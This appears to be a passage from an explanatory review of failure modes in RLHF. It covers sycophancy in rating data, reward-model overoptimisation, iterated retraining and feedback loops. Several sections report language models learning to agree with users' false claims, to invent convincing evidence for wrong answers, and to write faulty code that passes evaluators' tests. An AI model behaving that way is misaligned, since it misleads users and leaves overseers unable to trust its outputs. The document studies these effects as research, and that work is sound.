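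Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' tastes and to repeat their mistakes. In a best-of-N test with another model, however, two of the three kinds of sycophancy declined. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be its only source.

Agreeing with the user is often the right response, but the 2023 analysis did not separate cases where the user was right from those where the user was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each reply agreed with it. The gaps below are the share of comparisons in which the chosen reply agreed more than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed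 less.

| Dataset | Who rated | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

These results weaken the idea that raters generally want flattery. In HH-RLHF, much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, and in Community Alignment raters hardly prefer agreement. But a reward model trained on many examples where the user's claim is valid may still learn the cruder rule that agreement earns reward, and apply it when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it, since they trained no models on the three datasets.

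Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because someone who holds a false belief will favour a reply that shares it. The large gap in Chatbot Arena on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, since Arena users rate replies to their own prompts. However, the comparison does not test the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their topics, replies and instructions.

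Replacing human raters with AI judges does not necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model against each guide and a counterpart that prioritised the opposite value.

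After 1,000 steps, models trained on the guides for the 20 values wrongly agreed with users 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for models trained on the opposite guides. The difference grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The researchers deliberately chose values likely to produce this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values moved the models in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that an AI judge can introduce the bias, but not how often it does.

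### Answers that convince without being correct

Raters who want only correct answers still make mistakes, and training can favour the answers that cause those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

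The team trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments and the other with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers within 3 minutes and 10 students to judge the programs within 10 minutes. The evaluators did not know which outputs came from before RLHF and which came from after, and they earned more for correct decisions. In all three settings, RLHF barely increased the model's correctness, but evaluators approved its outputs more often.

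| Setting | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after RLHF | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often.

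Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The training program had cut the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. Neither the model being trained nor the reward models could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could improve little except persuasiveness.

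Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment that had used the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore depended partly on other details of the set-up. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators, retrain the programming model, or test the task-specific reward. For programming, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect.

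Wen's team replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check long documents. This fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented its training as standard practice.

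The results are evidence that RLHF may make errors more convincing when the reward cannot distinguish correct answers from plausible ones. They do not show that RLHF usually does this when models and raters have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say it has already had this effect in products trained on user feedback.

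*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 percent. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### How pooled ratings favour the majority

Careful, consistent raters can still want different things, and pooling their ratings into a single reward favors the majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters always prefer short answers, 40 percent always prefer detailed ones, and a model starts by giving each kind half the time. The pooled reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training weights the reward by β = 1, the model gives short answers 60 percent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer them. That rises to 88 percent at β = 5 and 98 percent at β = 10.

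A model that follows majority preferences fully suits fewer users as more traits are considered. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style at once. If 60 percent of users hold the majority preference on each trait and the traits are independent, the model suits only about 22 percent of users on all three.

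A skewed pool of raters can also give a group more weight than its share of the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, measured the effect of correcting this imbalance. They drew a panel of 145 raters from the PRISM dataset by sortition, the random selection with quotas that citizens' assemblies use. The panel approximately matched US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion.

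They trained Llama models of three sizes on the panel's ratings alone, on everyone's ratings weighted by each person's chance of selection, and on everyone's ratings unweighted. They compared the models' behaviour with 75 principles that a representative US panel had produced in an earlier project. Under all six methods of ranking the results, the models trained on the panel's ratings did best, followed by those trained on the weighted ratings and then those trained on the unweighted ones. The differences grew with model size. In this case, the makeup of the pool mattered more than the amount of data, since the panel supplied only some of the ratings.

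A representative panel corrects the weight of each group, but training still combines all the ratings into one objective. A group that makes up a tenth of the population makes up a tenth of the panel, and training can still override its preferences. Developers may also have no reason to want a representative panel. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), representation does not matter if raters simply extend the designers' own judgment, but it matters directly if raters have authority to decide how a model should behave.

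### Separating disagreement from noise

One remedy is to train on every individual rating instead of the majority vote. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who scored responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Training on all the ratings reduced the models' toxicity by about 53 percent more than training on majority votes. Some of that gain may come from the extra data, because the full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings, while majority voting left at most one for each of 1,761 responses.

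Much of this disagreement may be noise, as the earlier evidence of raters contradicting themselves suggests. The data from Ali and colleagues give this some support. Ratings of the same response differed in 85 percent of cases, but three people picking points at random on a five-point scale would differ 96 percent of the time. Agreement on toxicity was also low within each group (women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black raters and White raters), ranging from 0.33 to 0.44 on a scale like kappa's, where 0 means chance. Group membership therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained, which could be noise or stable differences between individuals.

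Giving raters some items more than once can help separate noise from real disagreement. If raters contradict their own earlier choices as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is noise, and averaging more ratings will reduce it. If they repeat their own choices 90 percent of the time but match their colleagues only 60 percent, most of the disagreement reflects real differences between raters, which averaging will hide.

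Removing noise from the ratings can also make a model favor the majority preference more strongly. If careful raters prefer short answers 60 percent of the time, and a fifth of all ratings are random guesses, the recorded preference is 58 percent. A model that starts from an even split and trains at β = 5 gives short answers 83 percent of the time with the guesses included and 88 percent of the time without them. A developer who filters out careless ratings may therefore also need to reduce the training pressure.

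When groups of raters really disagree, developers can train a separate reward model for each group. MaxMin-RLHF then optimises for the group whose reward is lowest. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that this method performs poorly when that group is a minority. Their alternative learns both the traits that groups share and how they differ, and it improved win rates by up to 20 percent.

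Both methods need to know who belongs to which group. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) describes a way to find groups from the ratings, tested on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters. The simulation had three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers with 80 to 85 percent consistency, and real raters may not fall into such distinct groups.

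None of these methods suits a dispute over facts. If two groups disagree about whether a program works, a test or an expert should settle it, and a separate reward for each group would only preserve the error.

Personalised models protect minorities the most, because each user can have a different style of answer. But they can also bring sycophancy back. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures do not measure how often the problem occurs in real products. They do suggest that a personalised assistant should use stored information about a user to choose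 the style of an answer, but ignore it when checking the user's facts.

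## How the reward model loses accuracy as the model changes

A reward model can lose accuracy even if every rater is careful, consistent and unbiased, because training makes the policy's responses less like the ones people rated.

At first the scores are good enough to improve the policy. Past some point, called overoptimisation, a higher predicted reward no longer means a better response, and further training makes the policy worse. Simulations mostly support the standard remedy, iterated RLHF, although repeated retraining can also reinforce a reward model's errors, according to a 2026 analysis.

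### Why the scores stop fitting the responses

Suppose the first policy's answers run from 50 to 200 words, and raters prefer the longer ones because they leave less out. A reward model trained on these comparisons may learn that longer answers are always better. Reinforcement learning then produces 600-word answers, and the reward model scores them higher still, although no rater has compared a 600-word answer with a 200-word one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses length to illustrate this failure, and reports that optimised models at OpenAI wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

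Ratings are also scarcest for the high-reward responses that the policy produces as it improves. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's responses mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model's scores can become unreliable in the high range.

Random error causes a milder problem, even among familiar responses. Each score is the response's true value plus some error, so picking the highest scores favors responses whose errors raised their scores. If true values and errors are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of a predicted gain that is real equals the variance of the true values divided by the total variance. That share is half when the two variances are equal, and three quarters when the errors have a third of the variance of the true values.

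Random error of this kind makes progress slower than the scores suggest, but it can't make responses worse, because a fixed share of every predicted gain is real. It therefore can't explain cases where true quality falls while scores rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the raters and treated its scores as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised policies against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

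For best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, the KL divergence from the original policy is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the true gain followed a simple curve:

$$\text{true gain} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The number $a$ sets how fast true quality rises at first, and $b$ how soon the reward model's errors overtake the improvement. The gain peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, for example, it peaks when N is about 150.

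| Responses drawn (N) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The predicted reward keeps rising down the table, so a developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to stop at 150. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using values of N up to 1,000 and then confirmed it up to 60,000. The last row is beyond the range they tested.

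Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, and so tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with $\ln d$ replacing the second $d$ in the formula. It moved the policy much further for the same improvement, so a distance that would be extreme for best-of-N can be ordinary for reinforcement learning. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because true quality at any given distance was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

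Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the curve used for reinforcement learning to these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length during training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

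*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measures how much a developer gains by buying more ratings. A 70-billion-parameter model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. The best true gain each reward model could deliver grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 41 percent. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

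The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. In the theory behind it, the distance a policy can usefully move grows with $\ln M$, so ten times as many ratings add only about 2.3 nats to that distance. But every comparison in this experiment came from the original policy, so Aouad and colleagues measured the value of more ratings of the same kind, not the value of rating the new policy's outputs.

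### Rating the latest model's responses

Iterated RLHF changes which responses people rate. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers tested whether this change matters when the amount of data stays the same. They built two sets of comparisons of equal size. One contained only the original comparisons, and the other mixed these evenly with comparisons of responses from later stages of the process. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy on each set with identical settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

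Meta took the same approach on a larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model and more than a million human comparisons. New batches of comparisons covered the latest version's responses. For the third version, the team fine-tuned only on the best responses from the second, and the model became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions solved the problem. The team also kept older public comparisons in the reward model's training data and saw no harm from them.

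Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the effect of repeated rounds. If a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model at each step, the true gain rises by $b\,d\ln k$. The second round adds $0.69\,bd$ and the fourth only $0.29\,bd$, so returns diminish quickly. The prediction assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that each round starts where the last one stopped. It also implies that new ratings reduce the errors on unfamiliar responses but not the loss from random error.

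In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao, posting as leogao, distinguished three gaps: between the responses people rated and those the policy now produces, between the ratings and the reward model fitted to them, and between the ratings and what people want. Iterated RLHF mainly narrows the first gap and does not remove a bias already present in the ratings.

### Four rounds with simulated raters

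Wolf and colleagues tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of human raters. The large model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 410 million. The reward models trained on the large model's labels had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. Each round used one comparison for each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset, followed by 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Four rounds took about 35 hours on a single chip, and the researchers repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds.

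The researchers varied the ratings used to train the reward model, how they combined successive reward models, and the policy each round started from.

Pooling all the ratings collected so far worked best. After a single round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, with the policy reset each time, the true reward stayed positive at these distances whichever ratings the reward model used. Pooling helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. A sample drawn from every round, but no larger than a single round's data, did only slightly better than the newest ratings alone, so the benefit of pooling seems to come mostly from having more ratings and less from mixing old and new ones.

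The full pool held only 4,000 comparisons by the last round. A company with a million comparisons might gain much less from adding old ones, because each extra rating helps less as the total grows.

Combining the reward models themselves helped less. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, using the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With 70 million parameters, none of these did clearly better than using the latest reward model. With 160 million, using the average or lowest score came close to matching pooled ratings by the fourth round. Such groups of models, called ensembles, were a popular proposal against overoptimisation, but leogao had guessed that ten small reward models, combined in the simplest way, would do much worse than a single one ten times as large. An ensemble also takes more compute during training, since every model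 in it has to score every response.

Whether training could recover from a mistake depended on where the policy started each round. When Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its fine-tuned version at the start of each round, it improved with every round. When they used the same kind of sampled ratings but continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied after long training. If nearly all the responses share a fault, a better reward model has few good alternatives to reinforce.

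A compromise was to start each round from a policy partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most could not recover. Resetting the policy avoids the problem but requires repeated work. Anthropic and Meta both reset their policies.

Gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every set-up. The averages also don't show all of it. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of predicted and true scores, the two diverged again at large distances, even in the last round.

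### A policy that trains its own judge

In these experiments, retraining made the reward model more accurate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how retraining could instead keep a policy misaligned.

Gauthier and colleagues treat each predicted reward as the response's true value plus an error. Training makes high-scoring responses more common whether the score comes from value or error, so overrated responses spread. Raters then judge these responses, and the developer retrains the reward model on their ratings. If the ratings are accurate, the new reward model corrects the scores it got wrong. But its parameters affect the scores of many responses, and if the model is too small to represent what people want, correcting some scores makes others wrong. The policy then moves towards the newly overrated responses. Gauthier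 and colleagues call the result alignment collapse.

Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this, because it treats the reward model as fixed. In reality, a change in the policy also changes the next reward model. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the reward model's. Let $J(\theta,\phi)$ be the usual training objective, which is the average predicted reward minus the KL penalty, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that results from retraining on the responses of policy $\theta$. The full effect of a small change in the policy is then

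$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training follows the first term, which measures how the change affects reward under the current reward model. The second term, which ordinary training omits, measures how the change alters the retrained reward model and thereby the reward. Gauthier and colleagues call this second term parameter steering.

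Including the second term amounts to giving each response a different reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\; I(x,y) \big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if response $y$ counted slightly more in retraining. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction that would most increase the policy's average reward. The term in angle brackets measures how closely the two directions align. A response therefore gets a bonus if rating it would make the next reward model score the policy higher, and a deduction if it would lead to lower scores.

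The formula does not rule out manipulating the reward model, but Gauthier and colleagues argue that it discourages manipulation when the ratings are accurate. If the reward model overrates a response, rating that response and retraining on it will lower its score, so a policy that takes this into account has less reason to produce it. If the raters overrate the response too, retraining won't lower its score and the formula's deduction disappears.

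Computing the full term for a large model would be too expensive, so their method, foresighted policy optimisation, keeps only the effect of a response on its own score. For a reward model trained on numerical ratings, they add this correction to the reward:

$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi\, r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

$U$ is the response's true value, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction, and the last factor measures how easily retraining can change the score. For example, suppose the reward model gives 3 points to an answer that deserves 1, and 2.5 points to an answer that deserves 2.5. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the last factor is 1 for both, the correction lowers the first score to 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the better answer now scores higher.

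The reward model is needed because nobody knows $U$ for a new response. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a version that uses the change in a response's score after the latest reward model update. If the score fell, they take this as a sign that the response is still overrated and deduct more.

Their derivation assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution. In a small simulation, this assumption failed at all 81 points during training where they checked it. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction.

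### The test on a small Llama model

Gauthier and colleagues tried both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and used a frozen copy of it as the rater. In each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short responses to one prompt, and the program selected the highest-scoring one. The program then trained the policy to imitate that response, and trained the reward model on the rater's comparison between it and a response from the frozen copy. Within the reward model, only the final layer could change.

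Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Version compared with ordinary training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties | Win rate with ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the rater's true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% | 61.3% |
| Uses changes in the reward model's scores | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% | 52.5% |

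The first version consults the rater about all eight responses before selecting one, while ordinary training relies on the reward model alone, so some of the first version's lead may come from this better information. The second version uses only what a developer would have, and its lead is small. The researchers report a p-value of 0.029 for this lead, but they tested only for an improvement. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also trained each version only once, so a different random seed might have changed the result.

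The estimate behind the second version correctly identified whether the reward model was overrating or underrating a response, relative to the one it was compared with, in about 93 percent of cases. It changed the selected response in 45 percent of the steps. Scores on general knowledge tests stayed about the same.

However, the simulated rater preferred whichever response the frozen model found more probable, word by word, so the training never directly aimed for the truthfulness that TruthfulQA measures. The comparison is also only between the trained policies, not with the model before training, so it shows that the correction can help but not that ordinary training had caused a collapse.

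### Why the two studies reach different results

Wolf and colleagues found that repeated rounds reduce overoptimisation, but Gauthier and colleagues argue that repeated rounds can sustain it. Several differences between their experiments explain much of the disagreement. The clearest collapse occurred in a simulation by Gauthier and colleagues that involved no language. The policy was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and its true value depended on its distance from a target.

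| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, simulation | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ratings | Reward model with 7 billion parameters | Exact formula | Frozen language model |
| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters | Two layers of 32 units | Pretrained model with one trainable layer |
| Ratings used for retraining | Newest, a sample, or all | The latest 50 | Newest only |
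| What the rater judged | Two responses from the latest policy | Points near the latest policy | The selected response against one from the frozen model |
| Start of each round | Reset, partway, or latest policy | Latest policy | Latest policy |

In both of their experiments, Gauthier and colleagues always continued training from the latest policy, the option that worked worst for Wolf and colleagues. The reward models in these experiments were small or mostly frozen, and ordinary training kept few old ratings. In the simulation, the policy approached the target and then drifted away from it.

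In further runs of the simulation, Gauthier and colleagues widened the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units, and the collapse largely disappeared. Keeping 500 past ratings instead of one did not reliably prevent it, but keeping all of them brought the policy close to the target, even with the small reward model. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that pooled ratings work best. Repeated rounds seem to help when the reward model is large enough to fit the ratings and keeps learning from the old ones, and to fail when it keeps replacing what it learned.

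The choice of responses to rate also matters. Wolf and colleagues had the rater compare two ordinary responses from the latest policy, so the ratings covered the range of what the policy writes. In the Llama test, the rater's training labels only compared the response that the reward model already favoured with one from outside. These labels can expose responses that the reward model overrated, but the seven responses it rejected get no rating, so training may never correct the reward model if it underrated one of them.

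Neither study shows what happens when the ratings are wrong, because the simulated raters apply one fixed standard and their ratings are treated as the truth. Real ratings are much less clear-cut. The helpfulness reward model in *Llama 2* matched human raters on 81 percent of pairs when they found one response significantly better, but on only 55 percent when they saw almost no difference. The experiment with reversed labels by Aouad and colleagues suggests that random mistakes by raters may do limited damage. A consistent bias is worse, because pooling more ratings does not remove it and the correction by Gauthier and colleagues pulls the policy towards it.

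Pooling also depends on the old ratings still reflecting what the developer wants, which may not be true if the guidelines have changed or the raters have drifted. A developer could have a sample of the old pairs rated again and drop or down-weight the batches where the new ratings differ from the old ones, though none of these experiments tested this.

Big developers use reward models with billions of parameters and have large stocks of past ratings, the conditions in which both studies found the least trouble. But what people want from a chat model is far more complicated than the distance to a target, so even a reward model this large may be too small for its task. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), concludes that many reward models still perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of problem, and that their accuracy on standard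 tests may not predict how useful they are in training.

Before retraining the reward model, a developer can measure its loss of accuracy by testing it on the newest batch of comparisons, which it has never seen. If its scores matched the raters' choices on 70 percent of comparisons from the previous policy but only 60 percent from the latest one, it has become less accurate on the latest policy's responses, unless the new pairs are harder to tell apart or the raters have changed. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing its reward models.

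### Updating the reward model during training

Human ratings arrive in weekly batches, while a policy can change a great deal in a day. Some recent methods therefore update the reward model during reinforcement learning without waiting for new human ratings.

In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SAVE, a method in which the reward model learns from its own scores. An added component estimates the average reward the current policy will earn on each prompt. The policy writes a group of responses, and the method treats those scoring above the estimate as good and those below it as bad. It filters out responses close to the estimate, strictly at first and more leniently later. It then adjusts the reward model to widen the gap between good and bad responses, and uses the adjusted scores to train the policy.

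SAVE raised the average accuracy of an open reward model with 3 billion parameters from 76.0 to 77.3 percent on six standard tests. Further training on an existing set of comparisons raised it to 76.4 percent. With the policy frozen, SAVE reached 76.5 percent, so most of the improvement depended on fresh responses from a changing policy.

The improved reward model also produced better policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the original reward model lowered a 4-billion-parameter policy's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 31.9 to 30.2 percent, although its results on an easier test improved. A new policy trained with the improved reward model won 33.9 percent. R2M, a rival method that gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity, reached 32.6 percent. A language model judged all of these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge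 that human judgments would be stronger evidence.

SAVE adds no outside information about which responses are good. If the reward model overrates long answers, they will tend to score above the estimate, count as good and score still higher after the update. Errors reinforce themselves more directly here than in the process Gauthier and colleagues describe, where accurate ratings at least correct the responses that raters see. The method is also sensitive to how the estimate is made. When the researchers replaced the learned estimate with the plain average of each group's scores, accuracy on the six tests fell to 68.6 percent, well below where it had started.

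Another approach makes better use of the human ratings a developer already has. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama that adjusts for changes in the policy by training the reward model with more weight on old comparisons whose responses the current policy would be likely to write. This keeps the training signal tied to human judgment, but it can't help with a kind of response that appears in none of the old comparisons.

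## How a model shapes the data its successors learn from

Fresh ratings of the latest responses keep a reward model up to date, but they also mean that each model affects what the next one learns. Users can rate only the options a system shows them. A prediction can change the event it was meant to forecast. A model's outputs, including their recurring flaws and quirks, can also end up in the next training set as examples for the next model to copy.

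### Ratings exist only for what users see

Suppose an assistant can answer in two styles, and each truly pleases 60 percent of users. By chance, 7 of the first 10 ratings for the first style are positive, compared with 5 of the first 10 for the second. A system that always shows the style with the higher average now shows only the first. As new ratings come in, that style's average falls from 70 towards 60 percent, while the second's stays at 50 because nobody sees it.

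The system goes back to the second style only if the first style's average drops below 50 percent. That would take a run with five more negative ratings than positive ones, which has a $(0.4/0.6)^5$, or about 13 percent, chance of ever happening. In the other 87 percent of cases, the recorded averages permanently differ by about ten points, even though users like the two styles equally.

Users lose little in this example because the styles are equally good. But a second style that pleased 70 percent of users would get 5 or fewer positive ratings out of 10 about 15 percent of the time, and the system could then stop showing the better style permanently. Unlike ordinary sampling error, this error does not shrink as data accumulate, because all the new data concern the other style.

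The remedy is random exploration, which means sometimes showing an option that is not in the lead. If a tenth of the next 1,000 answers use the second style, it gains 100 ratings, enough to estimate its approval to within about 9 percentage points. The drawback is that some users see a worse answer. If the second style pleased only 40 percent of users, showing it a tenth of the time would lower average approval from 60 to 58 percent. Where a bad answer could hurt someone, a developer can have paid raters judge the rarely shown options instead, though they may not judge as the users would.

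Exploration supplies the missing ratings, but raw totals still favour whatever the system shows most. Over those 1,000 answers, the first style would collect about 540 positive ratings and the second about 60, although users like them equally. Dividing each total by that style's probability of being shown corrects this, since 540/0.9 and 60/0.1 both equal 600. The corrected total is less precise for the rarer style, typically varying by about 75 from one batch of 1,000 answers to the next, compared with about 18 for the first style. The correction also requires a record of how likely the system was to show each option, and it doesn't work for an option whose probability was zero.

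### The case of predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where to send officers. The officers then discover crimes in the places they visit, and those crimes enter the records used for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the classic analysis of selective feedback, models this process as an urn of coloured balls.

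An urn holds balls of two colours, one for each of two areas. Every day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and a single officer visits the area that matches its colour. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour is added. The aim is to divide patrols in proportion to crime.

When the two areas have equal crime rates, the patrols settle into a split that depends on the starting balls and on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so no one can tell from the records that the crime rates are equal.

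Unequal rates produce a worse result. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the numbers of balls for the two areas, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ their crime rates. The chance that the next new ball belongs to area A is

$$\frac{n_A c_A}{n_A c_A + n_B c_B}$$

Both an area's past total and its crime rate matter here, so even a small difference in crime rates compounds. With rates of 10 and 11 percent, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols, although its fair share is about 52 percent.

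Ensign and colleagues ran simulations with data on Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in 2016. Estimates of drug use in the two areas with the most recorded incidents implied that 56.7 percent of patrols should go to one area and the rest to the other. When the simulation counted only crimes that police discovered, it ended up sending every patrol to the first area.

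Residents' crime reports do not depend on where officers go, so including them reduces the effect. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula for this version of the urn gives the first area about 60 percent of patrols, which is much closer to the right answer. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, and they cite considerable evidence that reporting varies between areas.

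Their remedy is to discard records from each area in proportion to how often officers visit it. If officers go to area A on 90 percent of days and area B on the other 10 percent, the system drops 90 percent of the crimes they discover in A and 10 percent of those in B. On average, this has the same effect as the reweighting described above. It is also wasteful, because with equal crime rates and this 90 to 10 split, it discards 82 percent of the discovered crimes.

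The team tested the filter on the prediction method of PredPol, a system in use in Los Angeles and other US cities, by changing only the data it received. The simulated system retrained every day on the previous 180 days of records. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, the unfiltered predictions varied wildly and did not settle at the correct split, while the filtered ones fluctuated around it. The filter corrects for where officers go but cannot correct for what they notice or choose to record once there, because the analysis assumes that they discover crime at its true rate.

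### Predictions that change the outcome

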